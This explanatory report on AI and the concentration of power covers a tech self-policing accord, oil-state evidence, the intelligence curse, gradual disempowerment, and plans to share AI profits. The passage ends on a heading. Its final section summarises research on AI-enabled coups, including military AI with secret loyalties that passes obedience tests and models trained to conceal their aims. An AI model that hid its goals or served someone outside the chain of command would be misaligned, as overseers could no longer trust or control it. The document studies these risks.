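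Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. As Görgen describes the accord, no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. A company that waited as long as OpenAI did to tell a foreign government about a breach would face no penalty under the accord.

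Because the reports go to the board, their effect depends on who chose the directors. At SpaceX, an auditor who found Grok's safeguards too weak would report to people Musk can replace. At OpenAI, the auditor would report to directors who answer to the foundation. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump official. According to Fried and Reiter's list, the trust chose only Narasimhan, so if the two disagreed, the committee could lack a majority for acting on a report.

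According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and a law could fill most of the gaps without a government takeover of the companies. It could require auditors to send serious findings to a regulator, set a deadline for telling the victims of a breach, and fine companies that miss it. With a three-day deadline, Australia would have received its warning in August. The regulator would also need some independence from the president, who has praised the companies for policing themselves and has promised not to restrict the development of AI.

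## Oil states as a test of whether rulers share wealth they can earn without workers

Boards, courts and regulators are formal checks on whoever controls AI, but people in power also face an informal check because they need other people's work. A government that relies on taxes loses money when workers are ill or on strike, and it needs soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. If AI did most of this work, a government could grow rich without needing most of its people.

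No country has automated most of its work, so the closest evidence comes from oil, which a small workforce can extract for a country of millions. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on rents, meaning income well beyond the cost of production. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition, in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people do the work that produces them. Highly automated production would share the last feature. Whether it shared the other two would depend on who owned the machines and who bought their output.

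### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He estimated how a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, affected its score five years later, after accounting for its income, religion, earlier score and membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil dependence at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. That fits the theory, because farming employs many more people for the same income.

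Oil did more damage in poor countries. Ross estimates that an oil find worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

One explanation is that a government with oil money can keep taxes low and pay off potential opponents, so fewer people demand a say in government. When Ross added data on taxes, the apparent effect of oil fell by 17%, so low taxes seem to explain some of the effect but not most of it. He found weaker evidence that oil money keeps autocrats in power by paying for larger armies.

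Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A country may have some lasting feature, such as a weak state, that makes it both autocratic and dependent on oil. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher. Nineteen tended to be more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross had noted in a footnote in 2001 that his own result lost statistical significance when he controlled for each country's lasting features.

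Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate raised their share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, oil producers were still becoming more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had noticed, but other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

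The size of the effect is less certain. If oil began to affect democracy in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. Because the estimate changes so much with the starting year, it doesn't support precise predictions about AI.

Better evidence comes from countries whose oil began to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their year of peak production. Fifteen years after the peak, the countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Where data existed, government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years of the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. Geology partly determines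 when production peaks, which makes it less likely that politics caused both the fall in production and the rise in democracy.

O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run link between oil rents and three measures of democracy and civil rights. Ross found in 2001 that other minerals were at least as harmful to democracy as oil, but in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) he limits the claim to petroleum, which he says makes authoritarian governments last longer.

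Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Guyana is a recent example. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that its democracy faces serious threats, but from ethnic division and winner-take-all elections rather than from its new oil.

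### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Norway and Equatorial Guinea show how differently governments can use oil wealth.

| | Norway | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Government before the oil boom | A stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption | A dictatorship; Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979 |
| Legal owner of the oil | The state | The state |
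| Who controls the income | An elected parliament | The president and a small circle around him |
| What citizens received | Good public services and a national savings fund | Very little; most people stayed extremely poor |

Public ownership of oil did not protect people in Equatorial Guinea, because they had no control over the state that owned it. Norwegians already controlled their state when companies found oil in the North Sea. By 2025 their savings fund held over $300,000 per person, and some people propose it as a model for AI profits.

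Oman complicates the contrast because it was also an autocracy. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare it with Equatorial Guinea in a passage quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous spending like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt.

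*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, overlooks this when it states that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. A country where fewer than 1% of children die young is a poor example of abject poverty.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory offers a general explanation for these differences. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office, such as half the voters in a fair election or a few generals in a dictatorship. The theory assumes leaders want above all to keep their jobs. They can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash and contracts, or with public goods that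 benefit everyone, such as clinics and honest courts.

Even a ruler who cares about nobody can satisfy a large coalition more cheaply with public goods than with cash. Suppose the ruler has 1,000 units to spend, and spending them all on public goods would give every resident a benefit worth 5. Ten key supporters would prefer cash because they could receive 100 each, but 1,000 supporters would prefer public goods because they could receive only 1 each in cash. Giving each of the 1,000 a benefit worth 1 would take 1,000 units in cash but only 200 units spent on public goods.

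A ruler can also keep a small coalition loyal more easily if many people could replace its members. If a rival would choose ten supporters at random from a selectorate of 10,000, a defector would have a one in 1,000 chance of being chosen. Supporters with such poor prospects under a rival will accept less, so the ruler can keep more.

The source of the ruler's income matters too. Suppose the ruler can spend 400 of the 1,000 units on services worth 2 to every resident, then divide the rest among key supporters. The services bring in another 600 units if the state taxes workers, because those workers become more productive, but they don't change its income if it sells oil.

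| Source of income | Key supporters | Gain per supporter if the ruler pays only cash | Gain per supporter if the ruler funds services first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on workers | 10 | 100 | 122 |
| Taxes on workers | 1,000 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Oil | 10 | 100 | 62 |
| Oil | 1,000 | 1 | 2.6 |

With these invented figures, the ruler neglects the public only when the state's income comes from oil and the ruler's coalition is small. This result fits both Equatorial Guinea and Wiens and colleagues' finding that resource wealth does little to weaken democracies. AI that replaced workers would change the state's income in the same way as a switch from taxes to oil. Voters would still get services if the ruler still needed their votes.

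### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would give every government and large company the incentives of an oil state. Their argument has five steps:

1. Governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because voters or rebels can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI comes to do most jobs better and more cheaply, so educating and employing people no longer pays.
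3. Governments and companies earn their money from AI instead, and invest it in data centres, energy and robots.
4. People without wages can no longer bargain with employers or influence the economy by what they buy.
5. Those in power no longer need to provide for them, and so stop doing it.

A common objection is that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer human teachers, but doubt that anyone would have an incentive to fund the schools.

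They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. AI does not run out as oil does, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. Rulers' fear of revolt, which helped people in Oman, might then disappear, because thorough surveillance and autonomous drones would make crowds less of a threat. Evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest in Chinese cities gives this some support, though police there still relied on human officers.

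Drago and Laine think cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they also cite cases where technology changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much larger forces, and power spread more widely. Drago and Laine hope that people can choose to build the kinds of AI that make ordinary workers more useful, as iron did for ordinary soldiers.

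### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar loss of power that doesn't require a selfish ruler. In their account, people keep economies, governments and cultures working in their interest in two ways. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and judgement, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and cooperative. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

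As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. A bank might want to keep human loan officers, but if a rival's AI makes better decisions at a tenth of the cost, the bank must copy it or lose customers. A ministry whose staff still draft its rules, or an army that waits for human decisions, faces similar pressure from foreign competitors. Each organisation has a sensible reason for its choice, and nobody decides that people should lose control.

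The losses can then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would protect people from the labour market, but it could also make them more dependent on a state that no longer needs them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and might not be able to recover that power, even if every AI system were aligned.

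In the intelligence curse, some people stay in charge and keep the gains, so it matters a great deal who they are and whether anyone can remove them. A generous or accountable ruler could share the wealth. Kulveit and colleagues think a generous ruler would face the same competition as a selfish one and might eventually control very little, so changing the ruler helps less than changing the rules for all the competitors at once. Neither argument requires anyone to seize power suddenly, and the two overlap, because Drago and Laine also worry that a country that taxed AI to support its people could fall behind one that didn't.

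*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption is questionable because gradual change gives people time to react. People who lost their jobs could still vote, and might use their votes to slow automation long before it was complete. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape public opinion and policy. Evidence from oil states supports their account only in part, because it shows what can happen when a government doesn't need taxes but reveals little about an economy or a culture that doesn't need people.

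### How closely AI resembles oil

Most of the income from AI now goes to companies rather than governments. Private companies also kept most oil rents before the 1970s, when oil had no clear effect on democracy. If the comparison holds, an autocrat who took over the country's AI companies would be harder to remove than one who left them in private hands. But the history of oil also shows that governments can quickly take such income once it becomes large enough. The big oil companies mostly extracted oil abroad, whereas leading AI companies can lobby the governments of their own countries.

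AI also comes from competing firms rather than a single oil field, and competition can spread the gains. Suppose a model costs $10,000 a year to run and saves a clinic $100,000. A monopolist could charge nearly $100,000, but if several firms sold comparable models, the price should fall towards $10,000 and the clinic would keep most of the gain. Drago and Laine still expect the owners of land, energy and data centres to keep earning large sums, because those things stay scarce.

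*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is less optimistic about competition. In its model, the lasting surplus from automation is a markup on the AI itself, and the AI's owners can move that income between countries, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost none of it. Norway's oil fields, by contrast, can't be moved abroad. A country that imported all its AI could therefore lose the taxes its workers paid without gaining any rents to replace them, leaving its government with little to share even if it wanted to.

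People who own shares in AI companies would gain even if they lost their wages. But ownership is spread much less equally than the ability to work, as *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out. One person can own a thousand data centres but has only one brain. A pension fund with AI shares would help its members, but people without savings would get nothing from it.

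Wages may also hold up for some time. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shows that, in a competitive economy, wages can rise while workers' share of income falls. For example, if workers' share falls from 60% to 40% while total income doubles from 100 to 200, their pay rises from 60 to 80. The paper still warns of dangers to democracy if workers own little of the capital. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a possible path in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore not show which forecast was right.

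The comparison with oil mostly fails in a milder future where machines take over tasks but everyone still works. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models such an economy, in which people work for private firms or in public services at the same wage. Its government would still need nurses and teachers, and would have good reason to educate them.

The most important reply is that votes and law remain when wages disappear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the returns from automation must go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In the invented example, a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters funds services even when the income comes from oil. Masi and Ricciuti found in *Oil discoveries and democracy* that oil's effects on democracy vary between countries. According to Drago and Laine's summary, countries that were already fairly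 democratic avoided the harm.

However, Norway doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue and Norwegians still run its ministries, police and army. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep the vote but lose the power behind it. In its scenario, officials come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, hand more decisions to AI, and then lose the skills they would need to check those decisions. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) cites a formal model in which automation and repression are complements, so that more of one makes the other more worthwhile.

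A vote has force partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a leader who ignored the result. If AI replaced them, the leader might need ten supporters instead of 1,000, and in the example the services would stop. A law that kept people in command of police and military units could preserve this check even if most wages disappeared. But a government would struggle to keep such a law if a rival's army could react faster without one, which is where Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competition is strongest.

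## Plans to share the profits of AI

If many people lose their wages to AI, they will need another claim on what it produces. Several AI companies have promised to give away some of their shares, and other people have proposed contracts, taxes and public funds. These plans mostly divide profits, but so far AI's users seem to have gained much more than its owners.

### Who gains now

Suppose someone would pay up to $100 a month for an AI assistant priced at $20, and the company spends $15 to provide it. The user gains $80 a month, which economists call consumer surplus. The company makes a profit of $5, and the other $15 goes to its staff and suppliers. If the user stops paying a human tutor, the tutor loses wages. A plan to share profits divides only the company's $5 profit.

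The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations and prices fell, so nearly all the rest went to consumers.

An early estimate for AI supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson reported that Americans would want an average of $98 to give up generative AI for a month. For about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, whereas the main companies earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States in 2024. People often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the $97 billion figure may be too high. The companies' revenue has also grown many times over since 2024. Neither estimate shows who lost wages.

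Users will keep most of the value only if competition holds prices down. Competition among AI models will probably do this for older capabilities, because open-weight models are much cheaper and only months behind the frontier. But many customers keep paying for closed models when a cheaper one would do, so developers can charge more than one would expect given the competition.

Competition is weaker among the developers' suppliers, especially chipmakers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Much of the profit from AI may therefore go to chipmakers and data-centre owners, which Anthropic's promises don't bind. Amazon and Google, which both sell computing to Anthropic, own 14.6% and 13.4% of it. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion,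 those stakes would be worth about $292 billion and $268 billion.

### Six plans

| Plan | Who decides | Who receives | Does it bind? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The company that signs, and whoever the contract names to spend the money | People worldwide | Yes, once a company signs | The company moves its profits elsewhere, or courts cannot enforce the contract |
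| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic's board | Whoever the board chooses | Anthropic has moved the first 5% into the fund; additions are optional | The board sells or redirects the shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The foundation's directors | Causes that fit its charitable mission | Yes, under charity law | New share sales shrink the stake, or regulators accept another restructuring |
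| 5% government holding | Congress and the president | Americans | No, it is only a proposal | Congress rejects it, or a later government sells the shares |
| SpaceX shares for children | Elon Musk and SpaceX | American children with a Trump Account | Only after the shares arrive | Musk or SpaceX breaks the promise first |
| Tax or public wealth fund | The legislature | Whoever the law names | Yes, on every company the law covers | A later legislature repeals it, or companies move profits abroad |

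A fall in share prices would also shrink every plan that relies on shares.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in a 2020 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they become very large compared with the world economy. The rate rises in steps, as with income tax.

On the report's illustrative scale, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output. It pays 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In a world economy of $100 trillion, the payments would be as follows.

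| Annual profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $15 trillion | $4.3 trillion | 29% |

Under the clause, Saudi Aramco would have owed only about $600 million of its 2022 profit of about $161 billion, which was among the largest any company had ever made. The amount is deliberately small because O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign while nobody knows which of them, if any, will make profits that large. Signing then costs little, since each company will probably never have to pay.

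Because the threshold is high, the clause might also do nothing for people who lose their jobs before any company reaches it. Ten companies that each made $100 billion would pay nothing, but a single company that made $1 trillion would pay $9 billion. The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most, because a company that owed $4 trillion could afford to fight almost any court or government.

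OpenAI once had a similar rule. From 2019, its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and its nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. If a $10 million investment had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in October 2025, when very large returns looked much more likely than in 2019.

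The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary shares instead. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) puts OpenAI's value in March 2026 at $852 billion. At that price the foundation's original 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, though sales of new shares have probably reduced the percentage. Unlike the cap, the shares give the foundation something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful.

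The foundation also chooses OpenAI's directors, so its financial interest can conflict with its duty to oversee the company. If halting a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have spent on medical research.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on October 18, 2026, a month before it listed its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares and suggested that the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Its main example was workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic also promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

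Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, but only the 5% for its "public benefit" fund is new. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) explains that the rest comes from older promises. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of the employees take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge.

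VandeHei and Allen (2026) calculate in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the fund's 5% would be worth $100 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. At the actual offer price of $83 a share, the 5% was worth about $70 billion.

The fund can also grow. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the rule from Anthropic's listing documents. Each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price, the board may give the fund new shares equal to up to 2% of existing shares. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The first three milestones are $124.50, about $187 and about $280.

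For a simple example, suppose that Anthropic is worth $2 trillion at the baseline and that it issues no other new shares.

| Value of Anthropic | Value of the fund if the board adds nothing | Value of the fund if the board adds the full 2% each time |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (baseline) | $100 billion | $100 billion (5%) |
| $3 trillion | $150 billion | $206 billion (6.9%) |
| $4.5 trillion | $225 billion | $391 billion (8.7%) |
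| $6.75 trillion | $338 billion | $707 billion (10.5%) |

The fund's percentage rises by slightly less than two points each time because the new shares also increase the total. The other shareholders pay for this, because each of their shares becomes a smaller part of the company. At $6.75 trillion, the additions would have moved about $370 billion from them to the fund. The board can add less than 2%, or nothing, and no outsider can force it to add more.

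Anthropic owns the whole fund, so the fund can share the company's money without sharing control of it. Until the fund pays something out, the shares have only moved from one part of the company to another. The board decides what the fund pays out until it approves another arrangement, and it can also sell the shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the fund's Class N shares carry almost no voting rights. A town that lost its call centre to AI could ask the fund for help, but it would have no right to any money and no say in what Anthropic did.

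An independent charity that held 5% could vote against management, because Class N shares generally gain a vote when an outsider receives them. It could not outvote the founders, but it could spend money in ways Anthropic disliked, for example on a campaign to slow AI development.

Anthropic chose a company rather than a charity so that it could use several forms of giving. A company can give cash to a business or a whole population more easily than an American charitable foundation can. But most such foundations must spend about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $5 billion for a foundation with $100 billion. State attorneys general can also take them to court if they misuse the money. Anthropic has promised to publish more about how the fund will be governed. It could set a minimum annual payout and appoint outsiders to choose the recipients while keeping most of the flexibility.

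### A government stake or a tax

Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Talks about the idea began more than a year before the Financial Times reported them in July 2026, and Deutscher describes them as still at an early stage. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5%. Altman reportedly wants the other leading AI companies to give 5% too (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A public fund would hold the shares and could pay the returns directly to Americans, as Alaska pays its residents from its oil fund.

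The payments would be small at first. Five percent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each person would get $5. If AI companies worth $10 trillion in total all gave 5%, the yearly payment would be about $59.

A government that owned these shares would lose money whenever it restricted the companies, as it already does when it stops Nvidia from selling H200 chips to China. The amounts are small compared with the federal budget, but voters who received an annual AI payment might also object to a rule that reduced it. An independent manager could hold the shares and have no role in regulation. The government might instead ask for more power over the companies, as it did with U.S. Steel, where its special share lets it veto some plant closures.

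Congress can raise money from AI companies without relying on voluntary gifts. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so a company with $100 billion in taxable profit pays $21 billion. A 5% shareholder's part of the remaining $79 billion is just under $4 billion. Raising the tax rate to 25% would bring in about the same amount in extra tax, and it would apply to chipmakers and data-centre owners as well as to companies willing to give.

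Shares have some advantages over a tax on profits. They can be worth a lot before a company makes any profit, and they keep their value if the company moves its profits abroad. A legislature could combine the two by using tax revenue to buy shares for a public fund. Future politicians could still change the fund's payments. Alaska's governor cut the state's 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

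A tax also lets voters decide, through their representatives, whether the money goes to unemployed workers, schools or everyone equally. Anthropic's board will make that choice for its fund, and the public cannot replace the board.

### SpaceX shares for American children

According to VandeHei and Allen, Musk thought Anthropic should give its shares directly to ordinary people. On October 19, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, he promised every American child one share of SpaceX, which owns xAI. On November 25, he doubled the offer. Lin (2026) explains in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that SpaceX will give one new share to each active Trump Account, an investment account for children created by a 2025 law, and that Musk will give another from his own holdings. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027.

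Two shares were worth about $255 when Musk made the offer, which comes to nearly $18 billion across almost 70 million accounts. SpaceX's half is worth about $8.9 billion, and because Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, the other shareholders pay for about $4.9 billion of it. The gift barely affects Musk's control, since it reduces existing shareholders' voting power by about 0.1%.

Once the shares arrive, they belong to the children and Musk can't take them back, which makes the gift more secure than anything Anthropic's fund has promised so far. But the families generally can't sell the shares for up to five years, and the price had already fallen about 13% between the two promises (Berkowitz, 2026, *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). A family that depended on the shares would also be relying on a single company.

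The number of recipients is uncertain too. The government opened more than 60 million of the accounts automatically, and SpaceX has not said whether accounts that no parent has claimed will qualify. Musk has also promised another share to every child each year, without explaining how.

The gift is the same size for rich and poor children. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband have promised a share to each of more than two million children, starting with those aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. Their plan does more per dollar to help people whom AI leaves worse off, but neither plan helps a childless 50-year-old who has lost a job.

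### Sharing with other countries

Musk's gift, Altman's fund and an American tax would all go mainly or entirely to Americans, although people everywhere may lose work to American AI. Where the recipients live makes a large difference to how much good the money does. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $2.15 a day. Dividing $100 billion among them would give each about $143, at least 18% of a year's income. Dividing it among all Americans would give each about $294, or 0.5% of an income of $60,000. If utility is the logarithm of income, giving the money to the extremely poor would do about 70 times as much good.

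Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a country or company could share: access to AI systems, the resources for building them, and money. The three differ in how much control the giver keeps.

| What is shared | What the recipient can do with it | What the giver can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Use it in clinics, schools and businesses | Online access, but not published weights |
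| Computing power | Train and run its own models | Rented computing, but not chips it has delivered |
| Money | Buy AI or anything else | Only future payments |

A poor country might gain most from money if its clinics need electricity and nurses more than a better model. But money paid to its government has the same political drawback as oil income, because it comes from abroad and does not depend on citizens' work. Paying people directly avoids some of that problem. Computing power is more useful than money to a country that wants its own AI industry, but only if the country also has engineers and reliable electricity.

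A leading state such as the United States has selfish reasons to share. It could offer AI to countries that agree to follow safety rules, enforce its export controls or protect its companies' data. Sharing could also win customers for those companies and keep a rival such as China from supplying those countries instead. Trump administration officials have made that last argument for spreading American AI abroad.

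Sharing computing power can also be risky, because a partner might use it to train dangerous models, let a rival use it, or become a competitor itself. Sharing might also be unnecessary, since companies already sell ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in most countries. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, but point out that people without computers or reliable internet access may gain little from a model officially available to them. The market may also take many years to reach them.

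The recipient also has reason to be cautious, because a state that provides AI can threaten to withdraw it. The American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly foreign users can lose access to a model. A treaty could make this harder by requiring notice and an independent hearing before a cut-off. The leading state might resist such terms, because the power to withdraw access is part of why sharing is useful to it.

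Some kinds of help avoid most of these problems. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, which carry little security risk. Anthropic's fund could pay for such projects without waiting for a treaty. Larger bargains, such as trading computing power for safety inspections, would need talks in which poorer countries helped set the terms.

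## Scenarios in which a few people use AI to seize power

Every plan for sharing the profits of AI needs someone to enforce it. Anyone who seized control of the government could repeal a tax, empty a fund or ignore a treaty. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how AI could make such a seizure easier. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI.

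The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. No system can do all of that yet.

### Why coups have needed many willing people

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided that other units stayed out. But the plotters still had to win over the soldiers in those battalions, any of whom could refuse or warn the government.

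If each person in a plot independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs 20 people has about a 12% chance of staying secret, compared with 73% for one that needs three. Mature democracies rarely face even an attempted coup, which Forethought attributes to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too.

AI that could do people's work would also make strikes against a new ruler less effective. The ruler could eventually dismiss even the allies who helped with the coup.

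### How AI could replace them

AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials while obeying a single leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. The robots may then carry out an illegal order, even though nobody bought them for a coup.

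The loyalty could also be hidden. A military AI system might pass every test of obedience while serving someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims. In 2025, building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The work would be easier to hide if AI systems did it, and if auditors had weaker AI than the company they were auditing.

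A few people could also have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and a government might merge those that remain. Safety rules may then keep the most dangerous models from the public and from most employees, while a chief executive or head of state insists on full access. For example, Anthropic's pause on releasing new models in November 2026 protects the public from misuse, but it also widens the gap between the company's models and those outsiders can use.

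The three dangers can reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys nobody else could order it to build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models. A head of state with the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, doubts that rulers can stop depending on other people so easily. Summarising an article written with Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky argues that a ruler who automates the state comes to depend on the few engineers who maintain it. The ruler can't judge their work, and they could delay a warning while a rival attempted a coup. Russia seems to recognise the problem, since the Kremlin offered IT specialists deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages when they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

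This is a good objection to the idea that a dictator could soon govern alone. Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from foreign companies, and another government could order those companies to cut them off. But the objection is less reassuring to the people being ruled, since a ruler who needs 50 engineers has far fewer people to persuade or bribe than one who needs 50,000 officials. And Forethought's most extreme scenarios begin after AI can do the engineers' work too.

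### One coup from start to finish

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a US government project begins in 2030. Forethought's proposed safeguards suggest who could interrupt it at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government merges frontier AI development into one project and gives its director very broad authority | Congress, by keeping several projects or dividing the director's powers |
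| 2 | The director replaces human researchers with AI systems that obey only him | Staff and overseers, if major decisions need several people's approval |
| 3 | Fearing that defence officials will misuse the technology, he has future systems made secretly loyal to him | Independent auditors with full access and comparable AI |
| 4 | The armed forces adopt the project's systems after tests that find nothing wrong | The military, by using several independent developers |
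| 5 | The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, and the director uses the military systems to take over | Human commanders, if they still control enough of the force |

Nobody needs to plan a coup at the start. Congress might create the project for sound security reasons, and the director might sincerely fear the Pentagon. But by the last stage, he has the power to remove the president and no one can force him out.

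A detailed story like this is unlikely to come true exactly. If each of the five stages had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. That figure is a poor guide to the total risk, because many other sequences are possible, but the calculation does show why interrupting any stage is valuable. For example, an audit that halved the chance of the third stage would also halve the chance of the coup.

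In another scenario, a head of state seizes power without military robots. He centralises AI development, keeps the best systems for himself and uses them to win elections and prosecute opponents selectively. He blames a foreign power for an attack that he ordered, claims emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies in similar ways before, but this one has better advice, from AI, and fewer officials who could obstruct him.

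### Safeguards and who could remove them

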